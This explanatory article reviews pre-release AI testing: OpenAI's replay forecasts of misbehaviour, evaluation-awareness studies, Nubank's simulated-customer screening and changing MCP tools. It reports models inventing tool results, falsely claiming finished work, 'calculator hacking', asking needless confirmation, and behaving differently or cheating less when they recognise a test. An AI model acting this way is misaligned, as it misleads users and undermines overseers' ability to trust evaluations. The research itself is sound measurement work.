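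The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026: roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. It covered only the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The engineers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or unhealthy effects on users, such as hate, help with violent crime and emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a tool call or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

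The sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and everything that came through the API or Codex. It would have included no conversations from a bank's support agent that runs on OpenAI's API, so the forecasts are of little use for predicting how a new model would behave in that agent.

### Forecasting the direction of a change

When deciding whether to release a model, engineers first want to know whether a fault will become more or less common. OpenAI compared the simulated rates for the candidate and the old model, which largely cancels any bias that affects both. As a benchmark, it used its existing "Challenging Prompts" tests, which consist of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. These tests cover nine kinds of disallowed content, so the three releases after GPT-5 gave 27 comparisons.

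The live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of the 27. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of these 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all 27, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

The 92% figure is based on few cases. The two methods gave different verdicts on five of the 13 changes, and the simulation was right on all five. But three of those five concerned extremist content, where the challenging prompts had drawn no unsafe replies from any of the models and so could not be used to predict which model would do worse.

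A release team also can't restrict itself to the rates that will actually change by at least 1.5 times, because before a release it sees only the forecasts. According to the published rates, the simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 of the 27 comparisons, and it got the direction right in 10 of those. That is still a good record, and it is closer to what a team would experience.

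### Forecasting the rate itself

Predicting how common a fault will be is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across the three releases was off by a factor of 1.5. If a fault occurred in 10 of every 100,000 live replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

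Forecast and live fault rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it looks, because some faults are common in every model and others are rare. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that assumes the rates won't change.

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a "no change" forecast, which repeated GPT-5.2's live rates. The simulation was better for 11 of the 20 faults but slightly worse on average. The p-value was 0.66, which means that a method no better than the "no change" forecast would do at least this well about two times in three. The table shows some of the best and worst cases, in faults per 100,000 replies.

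| Fault | "No change" forecast (GPT-5.2's live rate) | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.4's live rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

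The top row shows the method's best result, which is also the one that matters most for agents. Lying about tools became three times as common, and the simulation forecast the new rate to within 5%. The bottom row shows the worst result, for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three. Chance can't explain the error, because if the engineers replayed all of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, the forecast corresponds to three or four cases, and the live rate would have produced about 70.

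The overall verdict also depends on how the test weighs errors. If a fault occurs in a share $q$ of live replies and the forecast was $p$, the penalty is

$$-\left[\,q\ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)\,\right]$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. Errors about common faults cost more under this rule. The forecast for made-up facts was too low by a factor of 2.5, and it cost the simulation more than the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. Without that one fault, the simulation would have had the better average. Williams and colleagues write that they care more about errors by a large factor than about absolute differences, so their own test doesn't quite measure what they want to know. I would be wrong to discard the result for that reason, though, since they chose the test in advance.

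Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. The new forecasts were therefore blind to the outcome, but they used a pipeline update that did not exist when OpenAI released the model. The team then corrected two errors in its baselines, and both corrections made the simulation look worse by comparison.

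| Forecasts | p-value against "no change" | p-value against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Registered after release, before seeing results | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with corrected baselines | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts that existed at release did not clearly beat either baseline. Readers know this only because the team registered its forecasts and published every version.

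### Finding faults that nobody has listed

The audit in step 3 matters because a grader detects only the fault it was written for. An open-ended search might have caught the sycophancy in the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which OpenAI had no test for.

The evidence that the audit works is encouraging but limited to one fairly common fault that OpenAI already knew about. The fault, calculator hacking, first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new one that OpenAI knows of in the ChatGPT traffic it studied. The team later ran the audit on a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment and found calculator hacking there.

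For GPT-5.4, an audit of the live conversations found no new faults. In 700,000 conversations, a fault that occurs once in 35,000 should appear about 20 times, and it would appear fewer than ten times only about 0.5% of the time. Williams and colleagues therefore conclude that GPT-5.4 has no new fault that occurs that often or more. This assumes that the audit never misses a fault that appears ten times or more, which a single success can't establish.

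### Separating a bad environment from changed conversations

A forecast can fail because the test environment differs from the live service, or because people talk to the new model about different things. After a release, engineers can measure the two causes separately. They replay GPT-5.4 on its own live conversations. The model and the conversations are now the same as in production, so apart from chance, any difference from the live rate comes from the environment. The full error is then a product:

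$$\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4\to 5.2)} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4\to 5.4)}}_{\text{environment}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to 5.4)}{r(5.4\to 5.2)}}_{\text{conversations}}$$

A forecast can look accurate because two larger errors partly cancel. Suppose a fault has a live rate of 20, a rate of 10 when GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations, and a rate of 16 when it replays GPT-5.2's. The replay environment lowers the forecast by a factor of 2 and the older conversations raise it by a factor of 1.6, so the final forecast of 16 is too low by a factor of only 1.25.

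The environment caused most of the worst errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main reason was that they had generated the replies with different software from the live service, which they have since fixed. Tools whose results change over time, such as web search, are a more lasting problem. The change in conversations mattered less, presumably because people used GPT-5.4 much as they had used GPT-5.2. A release that adds a major new tool could change conversations much more.

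Any team with a staging environment can use this check. Before a bank tests a new version of its support agent, it can run the current version in staging on last week's requests and compare the error rate with the one recorded in production. If 2% of cards go to old addresses in staging but 5% did in production, staging misses more than half of these errors, and the bank should find out why before it trusts a good result for the new version.

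### Why last month is a poor baseline

Williams and colleagues also tracked the fault rates week by week. For the typical fault, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it did from one model to the next. The reverse was true only for the faults whose rates varied most.

Suppose the old agent's weekly fault rates were 10, 18, 12 and 20 per 100,000, and the new agent's rate in its first week is 15. That is a quarter lower than the week before, a quarter higher than the week before that, and equal to the average for the four weeks. A larger sample from each week would not show whether the release changed the fault rate, because the variation comes from real changes in what people ask and in how the service runs.

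OpenAI made some of those changes itself, updating system prompts and making other adjustments while each model was live, so part of what looks like drift may be the effect of small releases. A log would let engineers split the weeks at the points when each change was made.

A simultaneous control is still the best comparison for judging a release. Last month's rate is not a sound standard, even though the "no change" forecast was hard to beat on average. Before a release, when no live control exists, engineers can replay the same recent conversations with the old and new versions, which removes the effect of a changing mix of requests. The study sampled conversations from a wide window of past use, but the weekly figures later suggested that the most recent ones might have given better forecasts. A short window can skew the sample, however. For example, a bank that samples only from December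 will see too many questions about holiday spending.

### Tests that models recognise

Conversations from real users also have the advantage of not looking like tests. To measure this, Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to label each record of the model's work as real use or a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone might be grading or overseeing it.

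| | Real traffic | Simulated deployment | Ordinary alignment tests | Ordinary capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector labels it a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99–100% | 98.89–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Reasoning about graders or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

The detector relied largely on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of its mistakes on real traffic involved students with homework or users trying out the model. The detector's figures measure how recognisable a test is when a model is asked to look, not how often a model thinks about being tested unprompted. It labelled 99.93% of runs on a mathematics competition as tests, but GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned grading or oversight in only 1.46% of them.

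Newer models more often consider whether they are being tested. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation. That figure can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, which concern another model and other tasks.

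A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it would have anyway. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 leaves out how this awareness affects behavior. The card links awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, but gives little indication of whether those choices were better or worse than they would have been without that awareness.

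The few direct measurements don't agree. In a quick experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which the model cheated fell from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for the earlier Fable 5.1. These results suggest that a recognisable test can make a new model look much safer than it is.

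OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and false descriptions moved the results substantially in opposite directions. A model that guesses a test's purpose wrongly may therefore fail for reasons that would never arise with a user. Because recognizing a test can raise or lower a model's score, engineers can't correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount. They have to make the tests more like real use, and replay does that for any situation that real users have already produced.

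### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replay is much harder when the model acts through tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the original run. Engineers can reuse the recorded results only while the candidate model makes the same calls. If they connect it to live systems instead, it could leak data or damage files during the test.

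Williams and colleagues had another language model play the part of the tools. The candidate writes a tool call, and the simulator writes the result that the real tool would probably have returned. They tested this on about 120,000 Codex trajectories from OpenAI's own staff and gave the simulator four aids:

- The original trajectory. If the candidate repeats a call, the simulator can return the recorded result. It can also reproduce a failure such as a lost connection, which matters because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.
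- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container. Commands that need no network can run there for real.
- A searchable database of past tool calls and their results, which shows what a given tool's output normally looks like.
- Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator can look things up but change nothing.

To test how realistic the simulations were, the team showed a GPT-5.4 judge the same conversation with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. Without the aids, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 11.6% of cases. With all four aids, it did so in 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

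This is a large improvement, but the judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, and the team had tuned them against each other over eight rounds. A stronger judge or candidate might still detect a difference. A simulated customer database could also return a plausible address that isn't the customer's. No judge would notice the error from the text, but a card sent there wouldn't reach the customer.

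A more telling check compares the simulation's misbehaviour rates with known ones. OpenAI reports that when it replayed GPT-5.4's coding work with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates were "just about" within the margin of error of the real ones. Using the same set-up, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more in most categories. The study gives no live rates for GPT-5.5, so this forecast is less informative than the ChatGPT results, which were checked after release.

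The aids suit programming better than banking. Version control lets engineers restore a codebase to its exact state on a past date. A bank usually has no such copy of its customer records, and read-only access shows them as they are today. If the bank replays Monday's lost-card request on Friday, the lookup will show the replacement that the live agent already ordered, and a sensible candidate won't order another. The bank would need a snapshot of the records from Monday, before that order, to test whether the candidate orders a replacement when one is needed.

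### Rare harms

The method can't measure faults that occur less than about once in 200,000 messages. For a fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million has a 10% chance of containing even one case. But a service with 500 million conversations a week would produce about 50 cases a week.

Engineers could improve their chances of finding the fault by replaying more of the conversations likely to trigger it. Suppose they know that it arises only in the 1% of conversations that concern medication. If it occurs in one of every 100,000 of those, 1 million replays from that group should turn up about ten cases. Multiplying the group's rate by 0.01 gives the rate for the whole service. Williams and colleagues suggest this approach for future work. It requires a good guess about which conversations are risky, and it fails for harms that only a new capability makes possible,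 because old conversations would not involve that capability.

Deliberately difficult tests are therefore still needed, and real use can improve them too. After incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI paused internal use of it and turned the observed failures into adversarial tests that resembled real tasks in kind and length. Better results on those tests were associated with safer behaviour in production.

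### Privacy and outside access

Replay depends on private conversations. OpenAI used only those of ChatGPT users who allow the company to use their data to improve its models, automatically removed account identifiers and other identifying details, and published only aggregate figures. If a bank did the same, its agent couldn't look up a customer whose name and account number had been removed. The bank would have to replace them with invented ones that match invented records in its test database.

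Outside auditors have no access to such data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of 1 million conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free use of ChatGPT models. They replayed about 100,000 of the conversations with recent models. Forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. In the main study's comparison, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with OpenAI's recent private data. Forecasts based on WildChat identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

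Outsiders usually can't see a model's raw reasoning either. In the main study, hiding it from the graders raised the average error for dishonesty and similar faults from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that may be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled for one fault, concealing uncertainty, which makes sense because a grader who can't see the reasoning can hardly tell that the answer leaves out doubts expressed there.

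Anyone can also use public data to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. Petri, Anthropic's automated alignment test, had also been run on 11 of these models, and the two methods ranked them almost identically. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that the judge may favour models from its own developer, but the agreement with a competitor's test is evidence against a strong bias.

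WildChat is least useful for forecasting how agents behave. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six faults most closely tied to agents' work, including false claims of finished work and invented tool results, than for the other faults. To forecast how a bank's agent will behave, an outside auditor needs public records of agents using tools. Sheahan and Carroll call on AI companies to help create these records.

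## Nubank's testing with simulated customers and a live comparison

The Brazilian bank Nubank tests whole conversations before a release by having a language model play the customer, whereas OpenAI replays one reply at a time. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank used this method on two agents. Card Delivery answered customers who asked where their new card was, and it could order a replacement. Its successor, Card Management, handles a wider range of requests about cards.

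### The screening procedure

1. Engineers state a hypothesis about a proposed change, for example that a new prompt will reduce unnecessary transfers to human staff. They choose graders that measure this effect, plus standing graders that check for damage elsewhere.
2. They fix the criterion that the new version must meet.
3. They run the current agent against simulated customers and keep the conversations as a baseline.
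4. They run the new version with the same simulator settings and score both sets of conversations with the same graders.
5. If the new version meets the criterion, it can go to a live A/B test. Otherwise they revise it or drop it.

Fixing the criterion in advance stops engineers from picking whichever measure happened to improve. The simulation only has to reveal differences large enough to affect a decision, and the live test measures the smaller ones. Nubank starts new versions at 1–5% of traffic, according to the team's earlier paper, *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026).

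Guardrails AI makes the simulator, Snowglobe, which generates customers from a description of the agent and its tools, and optionally from past conversations. *Simulation-Maxxing*, a conference talk (Rajpal and Gupta, 2026), showed one such customer, Maria Souza, a 34-year-old designer who wants a credit card and writes curt, one-line messages. The model playing Maria reads each reply from the agent and writes her next message. The conversation ends when she reaches her goal, when the simulator judges the goal unreachable, or when the conversation hits a limit.

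### Mock tools in staging

In staging, the agent gets the same tool schemas as in production. When it calls a tool that stores or changes data, the simulator intercepts the call and returns a made-up response in the right format. Engineers call this a mock tool. Tools that only read data, such as a search of the bank's help articles, can stay connected to the real service.

The invented answers have to be consistent. If the agent looks up Maria's address twice, it must get the same address unless it changed the address in between. Snowglobe does this without a database by having the model that plays Maria also keep track of the facts about her account and write the tool results. As a result, what Maria says may match her records too closely, whereas a real customer may have moved house without telling the bank.

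*Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) took a similar approach with 281 tools from a production catalogue, partly because live tools limit the number of requests and often lack an isolated test copy.

Simulated tools can cause a grader to mark more successful tasks as failures. In *Gecko* (2026), a language model that judged whether an agent had completed its task recognised 96.7% of successes when the agent used real tools and 91.3% when it used simulated ones. It recognised 87.5% of failures in both cases.

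Mock tools leave the bank's real back end untested, including its delays, its stored data and the effects of its actions. For example, Gupta and colleagues require that an agent can safely repeat a call to any tool that takes an action. If an order for a card times out and the agent tries again, the bank must still send only one card. Engineers can use a mock tool to check whether the agent tries again, but they need to test the real ordering system separately to find out whether it sends two cards.

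The simulations revealed some technical faults, including a model server that lacked the component for reading tool calls. Most of the engineering work went into connecting the agent to the simulator, and the team had to keep the schemas, examples and login setup consistent with production.

### How Nubank calibrated its graders

Language models grade the conversations, so Nubank first compared their verdicts with those of people. For each grader, three analysts who knew the bank's card operations marked between 90 and 888 conversations as pass or fail and explained why. The majority verdict counted as correct. Engineers used 70% of the conversations to develop the grader's prompt and the other 30% to test it. An automated method called GEPA used a stronger model to criticise the grader's mistakes and rewrite its prompt, guided by the analysts' explanations.

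One grader checked whether the agent had collected a full delivery address. Its first prompt, about 12 lines long, marked the agent as failing when nobody needed a new card or when the customer had confirmed the address on file. GEPA's version was about 80 lines long and covered these cases. Accuracy on the test conversations rose from 69% to 89%. However, there were only about 27 test conversations, and a grader that always gave the more common verdict would have scored 78%, or about three fewer correct verdicts than the new grader.

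The four graders with published results agreed with the analysts 73–89% of the time. Errors this frequent make regressions much harder to detect. If a grader recognises a share $s$ of bad conversations and a share $t$ of good ones, then

$$\text{measured change in failure rate} = (s + t - 1)\times\text{true change}$$

If both shares are 73% and the true failure rate rises from 10% to 20%, the measured rate rises by only 4.6 points, from 31.6% to 36.2%. To detect this with a 5% false-alarm rate and 90% power, the bank needs about 1,800 conversations with each version, compared with 214 if the grader made no mistakes. Simulation makes this practical, because Nubank generated 100 conversations in under ten minutes on average. At that rate, 1,800 would take about three hours, even running one batch at a time.

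Gupta and colleagues also checked whether different models gave the same verdicts, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. On failures to replace a card, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 had a kappa of 0.95 with the improved prompt. But models can agree on a wrong verdict. The smaller model that Nubank tested as its grader matched the analysts on only 82% of these conversations.

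Some evidence suggests that the graders measure things customers care about. Gupta and colleagues compared successive live versions of Card Delivery and found that those with fewer graded failures had higher customer satisfaction. The two best versions cut failures by roughly 20–25 percentage points. But later versions also had more tools, so a general improvement over time could account for part of the relationship.

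### How closely simulation matched production

Alcobaça and colleagues tested the simulator on four versions of Card Delivery that customers had already used. For each version, they took 1,000 real conversations and 250 simulated ones from Snowglobe, and averaged the failure rates from five graders. They also built a simpler simulator, in which one model played the customer from a short description and another generated fake tool results.

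| Version | Failure rate in production | Snowglobe | Simpler simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| V2 | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
| V3 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| V4 | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |

Snowglobe's rates had a correlation of 0.74 with the real ones, and it ranked five of the six pairs of versions correctly. The ranking is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a random ordering of four versions would get at least five pairs right one time in six. Of the 24 possible orderings, one gets all six pairs right and three get five right.

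Snowglobe put one pair, V1 and V3, in the wrong order. They differed by only 0.7 points in simulation, well within the margin of error, so a careful engineer would have called it a tie. In production, V3 was 4.5 points better than V1. Snowglobe also predicted the size of differences poorly. V2 was 22.5 points worse than V1 in simulation but only 2.9 points worse with real customers.

The simpler simulator ranked V4 worst, although V4 performed best in production. A bank that relied on this simulator could have rejected its best agent. Telling a capable model to act like a customer is therefore not enough, and a team should test its simulator on versions with known live results before using it to screen new ones. The comparison warrants some caution because two of the paper's sixteen authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe, and the same team built the simpler simulator.

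Snowglobe's simulated customers also wrote far more than real ones, with a median of 111 words compared with 19 in production, so Maria's curt messages were not typical. The customer wrote at least 200 words in 14.9% of simulated conversations and 0.1% of real ones. Seven experts who saw only the dialogue correctly identified 42 of 50 real conversations and 35 of 50 simulated ones. Rajpal and Gupta report that 80% of expert labels called the simulated data usable, but this doesn't measure whether the data looks real.

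Talkative customers can make an agent's job easier. A customer who writes 111 words may answer questions that the agent would have to ask someone who writes only "card didn't come". *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by having 451 people play the customers in τ-bench. The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on up to 77.8% with simulated customers. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

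Simulated customers can make tasks harder or easier than real people do. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, sorted τ-bench tasks by how often an agent completed them in five simulated runs. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five runs, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in three of the five. Part of the first gap is probably regression to the mean, since the agent may have failed some tasks five times through bad luck, but this can't explain why it did worse than expected on the second group. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

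The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulation was less accurate for the second group. A bank that tests only with simulated customers could miss a gap like this.

Comparing two versions largely cancels a bias that affects both, but the bias can still hide the effect of a change. If a new prompt makes the agent better at questioning people who say too little, a test with simulated customers who volunteer everything will show almost no improvement. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people repeat a smaller set of the simulated tasks to check whether the ranking holds.

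### From five simulated versions to a live test

Nubank's engineers then built five versions of Card Management. They graded the simulated conversations only on whether the agent had unnecessarily transferred a customer to human staff.

| Version | Change | Unnecessary transfers |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | Starting point, with Card Delivery's prompts and tools | 22.4% |
| V2 | V1 with prompt and tool rules revised by hand | 34.0% |
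| V3 | V1's prompt and tools in a different architecture | 28.8% |
| V4 | V3 with prompt and tool rules revised by hand | 34.0% |
| V5 | V1's architecture, with a prompt revised using simulated examples | 16.0% |

The screen was most useful for the two hand-made revisions, which someone had thought were sensible improvements but which made the agent much worse in simulation. V5's advantage over V1 is less certain. Alcobaça and colleagues don't give the number of conversations, but if it was 250 per version, as for Card Delivery, a gap this large in V5's favour would appear about 3% of the time even if the two versions were equally good. V5 was also the best of four candidates, and the gap is not significant after correcting for four comparisons. Its prompt came partly from simulated examples, so it may be tuned to the simulator's behaviour as well as to customers' needs.

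Alcobaça and colleagues don't state the criterion that V5 had to meet. They write that each new grader needs its own calibration, but they report none for the grader that judged transfers.

Nubank then ran an A/B test of Card Management against Card Delivery. The self-service rate, the share of sessions customers completed without asking for a person, was 4.90 percentage points higher with the new agent (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 5.71). Customer satisfaction was 36.69 points higher (32.81 to 40.57).

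The satisfaction score comes from a survey after the conversation. It is the percentage of promoters, who would readily recommend the service, minus the percentage of detractors, who would not. It can range from −100 to 100, and a rise of 36.69 points would result if about 18 of every 100 respondents changed from detractors to promoters. Gupta and colleagues point out that an agent can raise this score by sending difficult customers to staff and keeping the easy ones. Here self-service also rose, so more transfers to staff can't explain the gain.

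The A/B test is good evidence that the new agent served customers better than the old one on these two measures, but it doesn't show how much simulation contributed. Card Management covered more kinds of request than Card Delivery from the start, so some or even most of the gain might have come with V1, before any simulated test. Including a third group of customers who used V1 would have isolated the effect of the later revisions.

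Nubank also did not report live tests of the rejected versions, so nobody knows how often the screen rejects a good agent. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026) gives another reason not to judge a simulator by a run of successes. Its simulator tended to predict positive effects, and it matched past experiments partly because most of them had positive results. A bank could learn more by occasionally giving a rejected version to 1% of customers, if that version's faults were harmless, such as long-winded replies.

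### Choosing a replacement model

Nubank also used simulation to look for a replacement for GPT-5.2 in Card Management. The candidates were open-weight models, which a company can download and run on servers it controls. Engineers tried 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations, varying the model, how much it reasoned and the numerical precision of its weights.

A search this wide can show which settings matter. Turning on reasoning in NVIDIA's Nemotron model raised the share of conversations in which the agent fetched the record it needed from 16% to 94%. Lowering numerical precision made no detectable difference. To measure how much results varied by chance, the engineers ran one unchanged configuration six times, and its combined score had a standard deviation of 2.2 points.

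They chose Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B with reasoning turned on, although the screen had revealed a serious weakness.

| Failure rate in simulation | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.5, before prompt changes |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the customer's details | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Replacing cards correctly | 25.2% | 25.4% |
| Retrieving the required information | 2.4% | 35.2% |
| Completing the conversation | 37.6% | 22.6% |

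The averages of the four rates, 17.2% for GPT-5.2 and 20.9% for Qwen3.5, don't show that the new model failed to retrieve information almost 15 times as often as the old one.

The engineers responded by revising the prompt for the new model. Alcobaça and colleagues report that this reduced the retrieval failures but don't say by how much. Nubank had met a similar problem when it moved Card Delivery from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. GPT-5 often answered without first calling the tools because the prompt didn't explicitly tell it to, whereas GPT-4.1 had called them without being told. Adding one instruction fixed this, so a team that tests a new model with the old prompt may reject a good model over a fault that is easy to correct.

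In the live A/B test, Qwen3.5 raised the self-service rate by 8.82 percentage points (interval 7.95 to 9.69). Satisfaction changed by −1.21 points (interval −3.97 to 1.55), which is compatible with no change but also with a fall of almost 4 points. The 95th-percentile response time fell by 25%, with no interval reported.

These results don't show whether the retrieval weakness is gone. If the agent promises a card by Tuesday without looking it up, the customer may leave satisfied, and the conversation would then count as a success on both live measures. Nubank could run the retrieval grader on live conversations from both groups and count how many customers came back with the same question within two weeks. Alcobaça and colleagues don't publish either figure for this test.

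### The claim of faster development

Alcobaça and colleagues write that simulation made development 4.8 times faster. Ten versions of Card Delivery took 212 days, or 21.2 days each, while five versions of Card Management took 22 days, or 4.4 days each. Rajpal and Gupta claimed a 20-fold speedup in their talk but didn't say what they compared.

The 4.8 figure comes from comparing two different projects. The Card Management team started with prompts, tools and graders that the earlier Card Delivery project had taken months to build, and with what Nubank had learned from that project. The amount of work behind each version also differed. Card Delivery's versions went through live tests, which take time because few customers answer surveys, whereas several of Card Management's were tested only in the simulator.

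Simulation probably saved time, because engineers could drop a bad idea without waiting for results from customers. To measure how much, Nubank could take a list of proposed changes to one agent and randomly choose half to simulate before live testing, while the rest go straight to live testing. It could then compare how long each half took to produce an improvement that was confirmed with customers.

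## Tests of agents on tools that change after release

Nubank tests its agents with the tool schemas that production uses at the time. But a tool that another organisation runs can change after the agent is released, and the agent may then perform worse even though it has not been updated. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, measured how often tools on MCP servers change and how those changes affect agents.

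### How often tools change

Liu and colleagues collected 515 MCP servers with 9,273 published versions and compared each server's original tools with its latest ones. Developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. The most common changes were reworded descriptions and new tools. In a separate test, the team contacted 1,869 remote servers every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth.

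The 54.6% covers each server's whole published history, so these figures don't give a rate of change for a typical server. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the official MCP registry for 89 days and found that about three-quarters of entries never changed. The most active 5% of servers produced 61% of the changes. Over 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed. If a bank's agent uses ten servers that each change independently at this rate, at least one will change in 72% of months.

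A registry entry is only a short summary, however, and the tools can change while it stays the same. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined 72,606 version records in the registry and found no tool definitions, because the registry doesn't store them. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, software packages or network address, which is about a fifth of all registered servers. More worryingly, 4.2% of the same group had moved their address to a different host while keeping their name. A bank that relies on the registry would miss most changes to the tools themselves, so it has to check for them on the servers.

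### How the experiment changed the tools

To measure the effect on agents, Liu and colleagues needed several working versions of each server. Old versions often no longer ran because the software they depended on had changed. The team therefore took 123 working servers with 1,272 tools and had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, write new versions. In each round the model chose one of 11 kinds of change and edited the server's code:

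- Tool: add, replace or remove a tool, or add one and reword the descriptions of related tools.
- Parameter: add optional parameters, alter the rules for allowed values, remove parameters, or add or remove parameters and update the tool's description to match.
- Description: reword the description of the tool, of its parameters, or of both.

Another model, DeepSeek-Chat, tested whether the edited tools worked. Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks on the original servers and on the versions after three and five rounds of changes. On average, a task came with 26 tools and took more than four tool calls. DeepSeek-Chat also graded each run from 1 to 10 on how fully it completed the task.

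In one task, a user wanted the morning high-speed trains from Beijing to Shanghai added to a travel plan. The original ticket tool accepted either a city's name or a station code. The agent entered the two city names, got every train between the cities and earned full marks. The changed tool still accepted either input, but its description now mentioned a second tool that could look up the codes. The agent looked them up and searched between a single station in each city, so it missed the other trains and its score fell to 5.

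The old call was still valid, so a conventional compatibility test, which replays old calls to see if they still work, would probably have passed, but the new description changed the agent's plan. In a similar task, the ticket tool gained optional minimum and maximum prices. GPT-5.4 set both to zero, found no trains and scored 4 instead of 10.

### Results for twelve models

| Model | Original servers | After five rounds | Change |
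|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 6.40 | 5.72 | −10.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.32 | −15.3% |
| o3 | 5.79 | 5.07 | −12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.73 | 4.96 | −13.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5.24 | 4.43 | −15.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.16 | +2.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 4.46 | 4.13 | −7.4% |
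| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.93 | +2.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 3.38 | 3.41 | +0.9% |

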